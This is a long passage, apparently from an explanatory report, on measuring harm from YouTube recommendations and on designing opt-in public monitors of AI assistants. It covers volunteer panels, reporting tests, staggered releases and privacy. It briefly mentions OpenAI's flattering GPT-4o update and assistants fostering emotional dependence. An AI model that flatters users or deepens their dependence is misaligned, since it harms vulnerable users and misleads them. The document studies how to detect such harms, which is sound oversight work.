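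Mozilla gave no rates for videos reached by other routes, such as direct links, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the average. Confidence intervals narrow as data accumulate, so the numbers of reports and videos behind the two country rates can be roughly estimated from the width of their intervals. Those numbers imply an overall rate of about 14.5 per 10,000, slightly above the rate for recommendations. If Mozilla used the same viewing data for both comparisons, recommended videos were regretted about as often as the average video, and videos found through search were regretted unusually rarely. The study is therefore weak evidence for Mozilla's claim that recommendations were "disproportionately responsible" for regrets.

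A later American study, which looked at extremist videos rather than regrets, also found that recommendations played a milder role. According to Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, the study combined a survey with data from volunteers and found that recommendations did not necessarily draw people into radicalizing videos. The researchers thought YouTube's 2019 changes might be one reason.

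The difference between countries is harder to interpret. The rate was 60% higher in countries where English was not the main language, and was above 20 per 10,000 in Brazil, Germany and France. Heavier viewing cannot explain this, because the extension counted the videos watched. But volunteers in those countries may have been more willing to report a bad video.

Mozilla acknowledges that reporting habits may differ, but suspects that YouTube enforces its rules less well in other languages. The reports give this some support, since 36% of the non-English videos that reviewers considered unsuitable were about the pandemic, compared with 14% of the English ones. A general readiness to report would have increased reports in every category alike. However, volunteers in some countries may have been especially worried about pandemic misinformation.

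### "Regret" as a case definition

Mozilla left "regret" undefined so that volunteers could report bad experiences nobody had anticipated, but this meant that two people who watched the same video might disagree about whether it was a case.

Forty-one research assistants at the University of Exeter reviewed 1,141 of the reports, about a third of the total. They used YouTube's rules as a guide and judged that 12.2% of the videos should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 14.2%). About a third of the unsuitable videos contained misinformation. The assistants were not experts in misinformation or illegal content, and Mozilla describes the judgments as subjective.

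The other 88% of reports were not necessarily mistaken, since a video can upset somebody without breaking a rule. But an estimate of how often YouTube showed people rule-breaking videos would differ greatly depending on whether it used the reviewers' definition or the volunteers'.

The review can also be used to estimate how much the volunteers missed. YouTube had published an estimate that about 17 of every 10,000 views were of videos that broke its rules. Mozilla argued that its rate of 13.9 regrets per 10,000 recommended videos was credible partly because it was no higher than YouTube's figure. But if only 12.2% of those regrets concerned unsuitable videos, volunteers reported about 1.7 unsuitable videos per 10,000 recommended. If they watched rule-breaking videos as often as other users did, they reported only about one in ten of them.

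### Random assignment among volunteers

In December 2021, Mozilla began to test whether YouTube's feedback buttons work. A new version of the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. Mozilla randomly assigned consenting users to six groups, according to its *Quantitative study*. In four groups, the button sent YouTube one of its existing signals: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In the placebo group, the button sent nothing. The sixth group did not see the new button.

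Over nearly seven months, 6,147 of the 22,722 participants rejected at least one video. The extension recorded each rejection and every recommendation, of which there were about 568 million. The study measured the share of later recommendations that were too similar to a video the person had rejected. Twenty-four research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs of videos, and a machine learning model trained on their judgments estimated it for the rest.

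Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the main results, based on the pairs the assistants judged.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with placebo |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The volunteers were still self-selected. People who install an extension to control YouTube probably receive more unwanted recommendations than most, so the study could not show how common such recommendations are among all users. A large sample would not remove this bias, as the Facebook vaccination survey showed.

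Self-selection does not undermine the comparison between buttons, because the extension assigned people to groups after they had joined. Irritable people, Firefox enthusiasts and fans of political videos were equally likely to end up in any group. If dropout was similar across groups, and one group received fewer unwanted recommendations than the placebo group by more than chance could explain, the feedback must have caused the difference. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy that worked on the study, explains that the placebo group shows what YouTube would have recommended without the feedback.

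The result applies to people like the volunteers, and the effect may be larger or smaller for other people. For example, a button might cut unwanted recommendations from 40 to 20 per 1,000 for people who mostly watch politics, but only from 10 to 9 for people who mostly watch music.

| | Share who mostly watch politics | Without the button | With the button | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 75% | 32.5 | 17.3 | 47% |
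| All users | 25% | 17.5 | 11.8 | 33% |

A trial among the volunteers would correctly measure a 47% reduction for them, but that figure would be too high for users as a whole. In *Bit by Bit*'s "Further commentary", the sociologist Matthew Salganik makes the general point that recruitment is critical when a treatment affects some people more than others.

The way Mozilla chose pairs for review may also have made the buttons look slightly weaker than they were. The assistants mostly judged pairs that the model had selected as likely matches, so 22% of their pairs were bad, compared with about 2.3% of all pairs in the placebo group. Suppose 24 of every 1,000 recommendations are bad, and the assistants review all 24 along with 80 acceptable ones, so 23% of those they review are bad. If a button halves the number of bad recommendations, they find 12 among 92, or 13%, which looks like a reduction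 of 43% instead of 50%. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* is probably right that comparisons between the groups remain valid, but its conclusion that even the best button prevents less than half of bad recommendations is less certain.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used software to simulate YouTube users in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Each simulated user watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the political right, and then repeatedly used one method of removing that topic from its recommendations. Pressing "not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage, compared with Mozilla's 11% across all recommendations. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations beside a video, where Mozilla also found the buttons less effective.

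Liu and colleagues note that Mozilla's participants may have kept watching similar videos or used YouTube's own buttons as well. Random assignment spreads these habits evenly across the groups, but they can still shrink the differences between groups, since a placebo participant who presses YouTube's "not interested" button is no longer untreated. Both results can therefore be right, because the button seems to work when somebody presses it persistently and does nothing else, but makes little difference in ordinary use.

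The sixth group showed how much a button's design can affect the number of reports. People who saw Mozilla's one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's buttons, which take at least two clicks. This difference was not statistically significant because a few very active people made it too uncertain. It became significant (50 against 23) when Mozilla left out everyone with more than 50 pieces of feedback, but leaving them out weakens the random comparison because the button affects who passes that limit. Still, if a monitor simplified its form, reports could plausibly double with no change in harm.

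### YouTube's objections

YouTube disputed both studies. According to The Next Web's *YouTube recommends videos that violate the platform’s own policies, study finds* (2021), the company questioned the definition of "regrettable" and said it could not check the results because Mozilla had not shared the full data. Mozilla had published its analysis code and defended the loose definition as a way to learn what users themselves considered harmful.

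YouTube also said that recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, accounted for well under 1% of viewing. This is consistent with Mozilla's rate for recommended videos, which was 0.14%. By Mozilla's estimate, recommendations drove 700 million hours of viewing a day, so even 0.1% would be 700,000 hours.

YouTube's reply to the 2022 study was stronger. In a statement quoted by The Independent, the company said its controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. A person who rejects one horror video may well want to see others, so recommending a similar video is not always a failure. Mozilla had conceded that one click need not suppress a whole topic, but replied that YouTube offers no other tools for preventing unwanted recommendations.

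This dispute has little bearing on a narrower result. YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" option should stop recommendations from the selected channel, but it only reduced them from about 0.4% of later recommendations to 0.1%. Some participants may have kept getting them because they returned to the channel through a search, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

Tubefilter (2022) notes that the volunteers may not have been representative and that Mozilla could benefit from criticizing YouTube, because Firefox competes with Google's Chrome. Mozilla lists selection bias among its study's limitations and argues that YouTube should release the data needed for a better study. Mozilla's running list of YouTube's responses to outside research had 22 entries by July 2021. In some cases, YouTube said its internal data contradicted a finding but declined to share the data. In 2022,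 YouTube pointed to a program that gives academic researchers more access to its data, according to 9to5Google.

Nobody outside YouTube knows whether the volunteers' reports changed its algorithm. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* notes that the company responded publicly but never disclosed any specific change. In its 2021 statement, YouTube cited more than 30 changes over the past year to reduce harmful recommendations. But it had used almost the same words in March 2020, months before RegretsReporter existed, so the statement is weak evidence that the study had any effect.

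### Private conversations and phone apps

RegretsReporter needed little private information because YouTube videos are mostly public. With only a link, a reviewer in Exeter could watch what a volunteer in Brazil had watched. A conversation with an AI assistant is usually visible only to the user and the company, and may contain medical details or family secrets. Reviewers would need the text to judge the conversation, so volunteers would have to hand it over, as people who donated chat logs to the Human Line Project did.

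Some volunteers do agree to extensive recording. The consent form for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022) covered browsing records, copies of pages from Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and the previous year's account history. An equivalent form for an AI assistant could cover every conversation from the past year. People with the most sensitive conversations might be the least willing to join, and monitoring would then miss some of the harms that are most important to find.

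An extension could count messages without recording their text, much as the first RegretsReporter counted videos. But it would miss messages sent through phone apps, which account for much of the use of assistants. If a person sends 30 messages on a computer and 70 on a phone, and reports one bad experience, the true rate is one per 100 messages, but the extension would show one per 30. If the person later sent 85 of every 100 messages by phone, the apparent rate would double to one per 15 without any change in the assistant. Accepting only reports about conversations in the browser would correct the calculation, but it would leave phone conversations, which may be more personal, unmonitored.

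## How an opt-in monitor of AI assistants could be built

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (revised June 2026), Jessica Dai, who also led the r/ChatGPT study, and three colleagues describe the parts a public monitor of AI assistants would need. Every such monitor has an evaluated system (such as ChatGPT), an affected population (such as its users and their families) and an administrator, the organization that collects the reports. Members of the population report specific experiences. The administrator combines these reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and takes action when certain patterns appear.

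Many existing systems collect reports but don't combine them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond to the customer. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but according to the paper, no enforcement or legislation is known to have come from studying them together. By contrast, the FairFare project combined pay data from rideshare drivers, and its statistics helped the drivers organize and influenced legislation. When the paper was written, there was no known public system for AI in mainstream use that had all three parts.

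### Who should run it

The administrator could be the company that makes the assistant, a client that uses it, or an independent organization.

| | Company | Client | Independent organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | A hospital, for software that writes up doctors' appointments | A charity or government agency |
| What it knows | Usage and the dates of all updates | How its own staff use the product | Mostly what people report |
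| What it can do | Restore an earlier model | Change its own rules or press the supplier | Publish results, lobby or sue |
| Main weakness | It can ignore or hide a bad result | It sees only its own staff's problems | It may run out of money |

An AI company could respond fastest if it ran the monitor itself, but the public would have to trust it to publish results that might hurt sales. An independent administrator is the better choice, provided companies supply update dates and user numbers.

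In a similar arrangement in aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). People who report receive some protection from FAA penalties, and the public can see anonymized reports (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) explains that separating reporting from enforcement helps because people are less willing to report their own mistakes to an agency that may fine them. As a result, few systems manage both to learn from errors and to punish them. Ordinary users of an assistant have little to fear from a regulator, but an AI company's employees might have more to fear, so they would need a separate, protected channel.

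### Single flaws and shared patterns

Some problems need only one good report. If a prompt makes three assistants explain how to build a weapon, a researcher can demonstrate the problem and the developers can repeat the test. Software security has had a procedure for such cases for about 30 years. The finder tells the vendor and allows time for a repair before going public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a version of this procedure for AI models.

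*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing channels for reporting AI flaws and found that people often don't know where to send a report. Only three channels accept anonymous reports, and the forms have between 7 and 53 fields. After consulting 49 experts, the researchers built a form with six required fields that can send one report to several developers and databases.

A monitor of diffuse harm could use much of this form. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, the user's location, and whether the person used a website, an app or another company's product. But flaw disclosure aims to resolve each report, while a single report of growing isolation may prove nothing until there are many like it. The monitor should therefore forward reports of flaws that others can reproduce and count the other reports.

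Proposals differ on how broad the criteria for reports should be. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. They would begin with a narrow list of severe events that developers must report, and leave milder harms to voluntary reports. This is sensible for mandatory reporting, but a voluntary form needs broad criteria because it is partly meant to find harms that nobody has listed.

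More than one group should be able to report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of those reports and added information to another 7%. Relatives, doctors and teachers may each notice things that users of AI assistants don't.

### A test for groups that report too often

An average can hide a badly affected group, as it nearly did with myocarditis in young men. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that looks for such groups as reports arrive. The test requires each group's share of all the product's users, called its reference share.

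For each group, the null hypothesis is that its share of reports is at most β times its reference share, where the administrator chooses β. If men aged 18 to 29 are 10% of users and β is 2, the null hypothesis is that they send at most 20% of reports.

One version of the test uses the same betting idea as the r/ChatGPT alarm. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 for each group and bets that the group's share is above the limit. Each report changes the gambler's money:

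if the reporter belongs to the group: new total = old total × (1 + λ × (1 − βμ))

otherwise: new total = old total × (1 − λβμ)

Here μ is the reference share and λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. The algorithm starts with λ at zero and increases it if larger bets would have done better on earlier reports.

With βμ at 20% and λ at 1, a report from a young man multiplies the total by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If exactly 20% of reports come from young men, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If 40% come from young men, the total typically grows by about 11% per report.

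The test flags a group when its total reaches the number of groups divided by the acceptable chance of any false flag. With 29 groups and a 10% chance, the threshold is $290. In the example, the gambler would reach it after about 56 reports, compared with 23 if there were only one group.

Dai and colleagues applied the test to the actual sequence of VAERS reports of myocarditis in 2021, using 29 groups defined by age and sex.

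| β | Men 18–29 flagged after | Males 12–17 flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 reports (March 23) | 241 reports (May 8) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (March 28) | 259 reports (May 11) |
| 3 | 80 reports (April 5) | 302 reports (May 15) |

The FDA's warning came in late June, so the test could have pointed to young men about three months earlier. But Dai and colleagues chose the myocarditis reports with hindsight, and anyone running the test in March 2021 would first have needed a reason to look at that condition.

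The reference shares also came from the number of people vaccinated, but young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine. A flag could therefore partly reflect that existing difference. The same problem would arise with chatbots and psychosis, which is more common among young adults. A flagged group may well suffer more harm, but someone still has to find out whether the product caused it.

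A second experiment used 2019 mortgage applications to three large US lenders. It counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Because the records included every refusal, the researchers knew which of 115 groups had been harmed most. Nobody had filed reports, so they simulated three patterns of reporting, 100 times each.

| Who complains | Reports before first flag, β = 1.2 | Flagged group's true risk | Reports before first flag, β = 1.8 | Flagged group's true risk |
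|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants in good financial health | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants in poor financial health | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

A group's true risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. On average, the flagged groups had been harmed considerably more than others, even when most complaints came from people whose refusals were easier to justify. With a high β, the flagged groups were more severely harmed, but flagging them required far more reports. A new monitor might take years to collect 16,000 reports, so it should start with a low β and raise it as reports accumulate.

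### When some groups complain more readily

To draw conclusions about harm from this test, an administrator has to assume a limit on how much reporting differs between groups:

relative risk of harm = over-representation among reports ÷ relative readiness to report

Dai and colleagues define readiness to report as the number of reports, including mistaken ones, divided by the number of people harmed. If no group's readiness is more than 1.25 times the average, a group flagged at β = 1.75 has at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average risk.

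Now suppose the assumption is wrong. Programmers make up 10% of an assistant's users and suffer no more harm than anyone else, but they are twice as likely as the average user to report it. They send 20% of the reports, which exceeds the limit of 17.5%, so the test will eventually flag them. With 29 groups, this would take roughly 2,700 reports. The administrator would wrongly conclude that programmers face at least 40% more risk than average, and collecting more reports would make this error more likely.

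The test can just as easily make the opposite error and miss a group that is being harmed. If teenagers suffer twice the average harm but are half as likely to report it, their share of reports will match their share of users, and the test will probably never flag them. It will also miss a harm that affects every group equally.

The mortgage simulation also violated the assumption, since one group's readiness to report reached 2.7 times the average. The test may still have worked because the groups that complained most were also among those that lenders treated worst, an overlap that might not occur in a monitor of AI assistants.

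*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) studied reports to city agencies in New York and Chicago about problems such as damaged trees, and found that some neighborhoods reported three times as quickly as others. It estimated reporting rates without knowing how many problems there were. The first report shows that a problem exists, and the number of further reports before an inspection shows how quickly residents report it. If 100 fallen trees each lie for ten days after the first report and attract 50 more reports in total, the rate is 0.05 reports per tree per day, so a fallen tree waits 20 days on average for its first report.

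This method needs several people to encounter the same problem, but other users don't see what happens in a private conversation. The administrator could instead use a fault known to have reached all users equally, such as a bad update. If programmers sent twice as many complaints about it as their share of users would predict, the administrator could allow for a similar difference in later tests. A panel of users could supply better information, because the administrator could ask members who had a problem whether they had reported it anywhere.

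### A panel and an open form

A monitor should combine active follow-up with passive reporting. It would send weekly questions to an invited panel to measure common harms, and let anyone report rare ones through an open form.

The administrator would invite a random sample of the population to join the panel, as Sweden's health agency did for influenza. Each week, members would report which assistants they had used and for roughly how long, then tick any experiences they'd had from a short list, such as losing a night's sleep to a conversation or canceling plans with friends to continue one. Most would tick "none of these", and counting them would allow the administrator to calculate how common each experience is among all respondents. The panel should also include people who seldom use an assistant. Their answers to more general questions about sleep and social life would show how common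 such problems are without heavy use.

OpenAI estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations that suggest heightened emotional attachment to it, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. If 20,000 panel members who use an assistant answer each week, and 0.15% of them report some harm, the administrator should expect 30 cases a week, with a standard deviation of √(20,000 × 0.0015 × 0.9985), or about 5.5.

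| Weekly rate of harm | Expected cases | Standard deviation | Size of a 20% rise, in standard deviations | Size of a doubling, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 14.1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| 0.15% | 30 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

At a rate of 0.15%, a doubling from 30 cases a week to 60 would be obvious within a week, but a 20% rise to 36 would look like chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 20% rise, the administrator would need about 15 weeks of answers before the change and 15 after it. It would take longer in practice because the same people may have the same problem week after week, so each week adds less new information. The assistant might well receive another update before then.

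These figures assume that everyone answers correctly. If 1% of unharmed members tick a box by mistake, they add about 200 false cases a week. If the number of real cases then doubled, the count would rise from 230 to 260, only two standard deviations. The questions therefore have to describe specific events, and staff should contact people who report serious events, as v-safe's staff phoned those who had needed medical care.

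If people joined the panel and answered at the Swedish rates (9.3% and 81%), the administrator would have to invite about 265,000 users to get 20,000 answers a week.

Even that panel would be of little use for a harm that affects one user in 100,000 each week, because it would include an average of only 0.2 cases a week, or about ten a year. But such a harm would affect 9,000 of an assistant's 900 million users every week. If one in 1,000 of them filled in the open form, the administrator would receive nine reports a week, enough for somebody to notice that they were similar. The reports could not show how common the harm was, but they could show what to investigate. If the harm proved less rare than it seemed, the administrator could add a question about it to the panel's list.

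### Checking who joined and what they report

People who accept an invitation will still differ from those who refuse. By Meng's identity, even a slight correlation between experiencing harm and joining can produce a large error in the panel's estimates. The best remedy is a separate survey that tries much harder to include everyone, as the Axios–Ipsos panel did by giving tablets to people who had no internet access. This survey could be small and run once or twice a year.

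A survey of 2,000 people would include only about three cases of a harm that affects 0.15% of users a week, so it couldn't check the volunteer panel's figure. But it could measure more common traits. If 10% of people use an assistant for emotional support, the survey would estimate that share to within about 1.3 percentage points. If the panel's share was 20%, the administrator would know that the panel over-represented these users and could reweight its answers. Reweighting would not remove bias from traits that neither the survey nor the panel measured.

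Chat logs can show whether people's survey answers are accurate. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked people who take paid surveys on the website Prolific whether they had ever used AI to help with one. About 11% said yes. A method that concealed each person's answer gave 14%, which was not significantly different. But when the researchers compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their survey records, they found that 68% had used AI to help with a survey.

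The donated records and the answers to the question came from different people. About 63% of those who answered used ChatGPT every week. Even if nobody else had ever used AI on a survey, a rate of 68% among these weekly users would put the overall rate at 43%, about four times what people reported. Some may have forgotten, or thought that a single quick question did not count. A panel that relied on memory alone could miss a similar share of AI use.

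An audit of logs should include members who reported nothing. Suppose 30 members of a 20,000-person panel reported a problem, and reviewers find no harm in the logs of 300 members who didn't. As many as 1% of the non-reporting members, or about 200 people, could still have been harmed. To show that unreported cases don't outnumber reported ones, reviewers would need to check the logs of about 2,000 non-reporting members and find no harm in any of them.

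Not every member will share their logs. Even among 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study, only 425 later gave Sehgal and colleagues their survey records. The administrator should therefore compare the weekly answers of members who donate logs with those of members who refuse.

The monitor also needs a record of when each assistant changed. Companies can supply the dates of announced updates, and the daily test questions described earlier can reveal unannounced ones. The provider Nebius AI told Chauvin and colleagues that it makes changes regularly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a cheap test that ordinary users can run without access to the model's internals. With these dates, the administrator could see whether reports began rising before or after a change.

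### Using a staggered release as a comparison

A jump in reports after an update may be a coincidence or the result of a news story that week. If the company gives the new model to some randomly chosen users first, those still waiting form a comparison group. If 2.0% of each group normally reports bad advice in a given week, a rise only among users with the new model would suggest that the update caused it.

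| | Week before release | Week after release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the new model | 2.0% | 3.0% | +1.0 point |
| Users still waiting | 2.0% | 2.6% | +0.6 points |

Something other than the new model raised reports by 0.6 points in both groups, so the model probably accounts for the remaining 0.4. Comparing the two weeks alone would have made the model seem responsible for the whole increase. The comparison between groups is fair even if the panel does not represent all users, because members are chosen at random to get the new model first. The same reasoning applies to Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons.

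The company would have to choose at random who gets the new model first. If paying customers got it first, the two groups would differ in wealth and habits as well as in the model they used. The company would also have to keep each user on one version and tell the administrator which members had the new one. Ideally, the members wouldn't know which version they had, because people who have read bad reviews of a new model may look harder for faults.

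The groups must be large enough, and the delay long enough, to show a difference. If half of 20,000 members got a model that doubled the weekly rate of a harm from 0.15% to 0.30%, we would expect 30 cases in that half and 15 in the other after one week. That gap is about 2.2 standard deviations and would become clearer in later weeks. If only 10% of members got the model, we would expect six cases among them instead of three, but six or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the model did no extra harm.

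OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o reached everyone in two days, too fast for a weekly questionnaire to compare users who had it with users who didn't. To study harms that take months to develop, a company would have to keep a random group of users on the old model for that long. This would cost the company some money and delay any benefits for those users, but it would separate the effect of the model from other differences between people better than any other comparison.

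### Harms without a laboratory test

No blood test can confirm that somebody is dependent on an assistant. The best substitute is to ask about events that other people could confirm, such as hospital admissions, on which raters of the Human Line Project's reports mostly agreed. For the most serious reports, the administrator could also ask permission to see medical records, as CDC's physicians did when they confirmed cases of myocarditis.

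To detect harm that users don't notice themselves, the panel could ask them every month about sleep, time with friends and loneliness, without mentioning the assistant, and compare each person's answers over time. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did something similar when they surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. According to The New York Times's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

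This is good evidence that questionnaires can reveal a pattern that individual users may not notice. It is weaker evidence that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may use a chatbot more. Relatives could use the open form to report what they have observed.

### False and coordinated reports

An open form is easy to abuse. A competitor's supporters could invent complaints, or a company's fans could flood it with praise. The sequential test is particularly vulnerable to a sudden burst of false reports. In the earlier example with 29 groups, ten false reports in a row from people claiming to be young men would turn $1 into $357 at the highest bet, enough to flag the group.

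The panel is safer because people can join only by invitation, but members could still let a chatbot answer for them. Sehgal and colleagues found signs of AI help in only 1% of 712,930 paid survey submissions, with no increase over more than three years. At that rate, however, 200 of 20,000 weekly answers would show signs of AI help. If a fifth of those wrongly reported a harm, they would add 40 false cases to an expected 30 true ones.

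A few people were responsible for most of the AI help. The top 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the affected submissions, and leaving them out reduced the overall rate from 1.00% to 0.40%. The administrator should therefore look for suspicious patterns in a person's answers over many weeks, as well as in single answers. Software that checks only written text isn't enough, because about half of the affected submissions included AI help with ratings, multiple-choice questions or other short answers. These results come from paid workers on a well-run website and may not apply to people with a political or commercial reason to lie.

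For the open form, the administrator could limit each person to one report per incident, hold sudden bursts of reports for review, and ask for a link to the conversation on the company's own site. Such a link is harder to forge than a screenshot, although a user can still provoke a bad reply on purpose. A real problem that affects many users should also appear in the panel, so a surge of complaints without a change in the panel would be suspicious. That check would not work for a rare harm, so reviewers would have to judge the conversations themselves.

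These checks conflict with anonymity, which some people will want before they describe a breakdown or criticize their employer's product. Confidential reporting is a reasonable compromise. The administrator would know who made each report but would not tell the company or the public.

### Privacy and consent

Donated logs contain far more than the conversation that went wrong. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people, or about 160 each. The logs also describe people who never agreed to take part, such as a friend whose illness the user asked about.

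The safest policy is to collect little data. Members could donate only the conversations linked to a report, plus a few chosen at random for the audit. Software can also remove names and contact details before anything leaves the user's device, as participants' browsers did for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026). The researchers released labels for each conversation, such as its topic and month, but not the text. They paraphrased examples and left out unusual combinations of details.

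Automatic removal of personal details is never complete. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025), which describes a browser plugin that recorded what people saw online, reports that the plugin's privacy filters could stop working whenever a website changed. Even a filter that caught every name would miss phrases that identify someone without naming them, such as "my sister, the only midwife on the island". Reviewers should therefore read logs on a secure system that doesn't let them take copies away, and the administrator should delete the text once the reviewers have finished.

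In Europe, users have a legal right to a copy of their data, so a monitor there could obtain logs without a company's cooperation. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect conversations. The files included the time of each message, the model that answered and the user's ratings. Because the history belongs to the account, it can include messages sent from a phone, which a browser extension such as Mozilla's would miss. Users can still delete embarrassing conversations before they request a copy.

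Consent should be specific. *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026) describes a Swiss experiment in which some participants could choose which data to donate, for what purpose, where researchers would store it and for how long. A monitor could offer the same choices. Many people will still refuse. In a preliminary study for the browser plugin, half of those asked gave consent, and the share was slightly lower during actual recruitment.

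Participants also need to know whether they can withdraw their data later. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between donors and their data, which protected the donors' identities but meant that nobody could delete a history on request. A panel can't copy this approach because it has to connect each person's weekly answers with their logs. It could store names separately from the data, have a different organization hold the key, and delete a person's logs when asked.

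The open form should also warn people not to upload sexual images of children and direct them to an organization that can legally receive the images. Possessing such images is a crime in many countries, even for someone who only wants to report that an AI system produced them. Of the 12 reporting channels that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance about this.

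### Cost and dropout

A panel that returns 20,000 answers a week would produce about a million a year, so paying members $1 per answer would cost about $1 million a year. FluTracking has kept its participants for years without paying them, but people may be less willing to volunteer for a weekly survey about software than for one about illness in their community. Letters to 265,000 people could add a few hundred thousand dollars, and the monitor would also need staff to read reports and telephone members.

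This would be a small expense for a large AI company but a heavy one for a charity. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* notes that foundations fund many outside audits, which often end when the money runs out. UberCheats, a browser extension that checked couriers' pay, no longer exists. Government budgets can also be small. The US AI Safety Institute had $10 million for 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues, who recommend extending existing reporting systems where possible. A monitor of AI assistants might do this by adding a few questions to a national health survey that already has a random sample, which would save much of the cost of recruitment.

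Dropout can create a false trend. Suppose 1% of panel members have a lasting problem with an assistant. Each month, 10% of them leave, perhaps because the questions embarrass them, compared with 5% of the other members. After a year, only about 0.5% of the remaining members have the problem, even though nobody has recovered.

Short questionnaires are the best-supported way to keep volunteers, as FluTracking's high completion rate suggests. The administrator should also telephone a random sample of those who leave and ask them the same questions. If 200 of them answered and 4% had a problem, compared with 1% of those who stayed, the administrator would know that the falling rate of reported problems was misleading.
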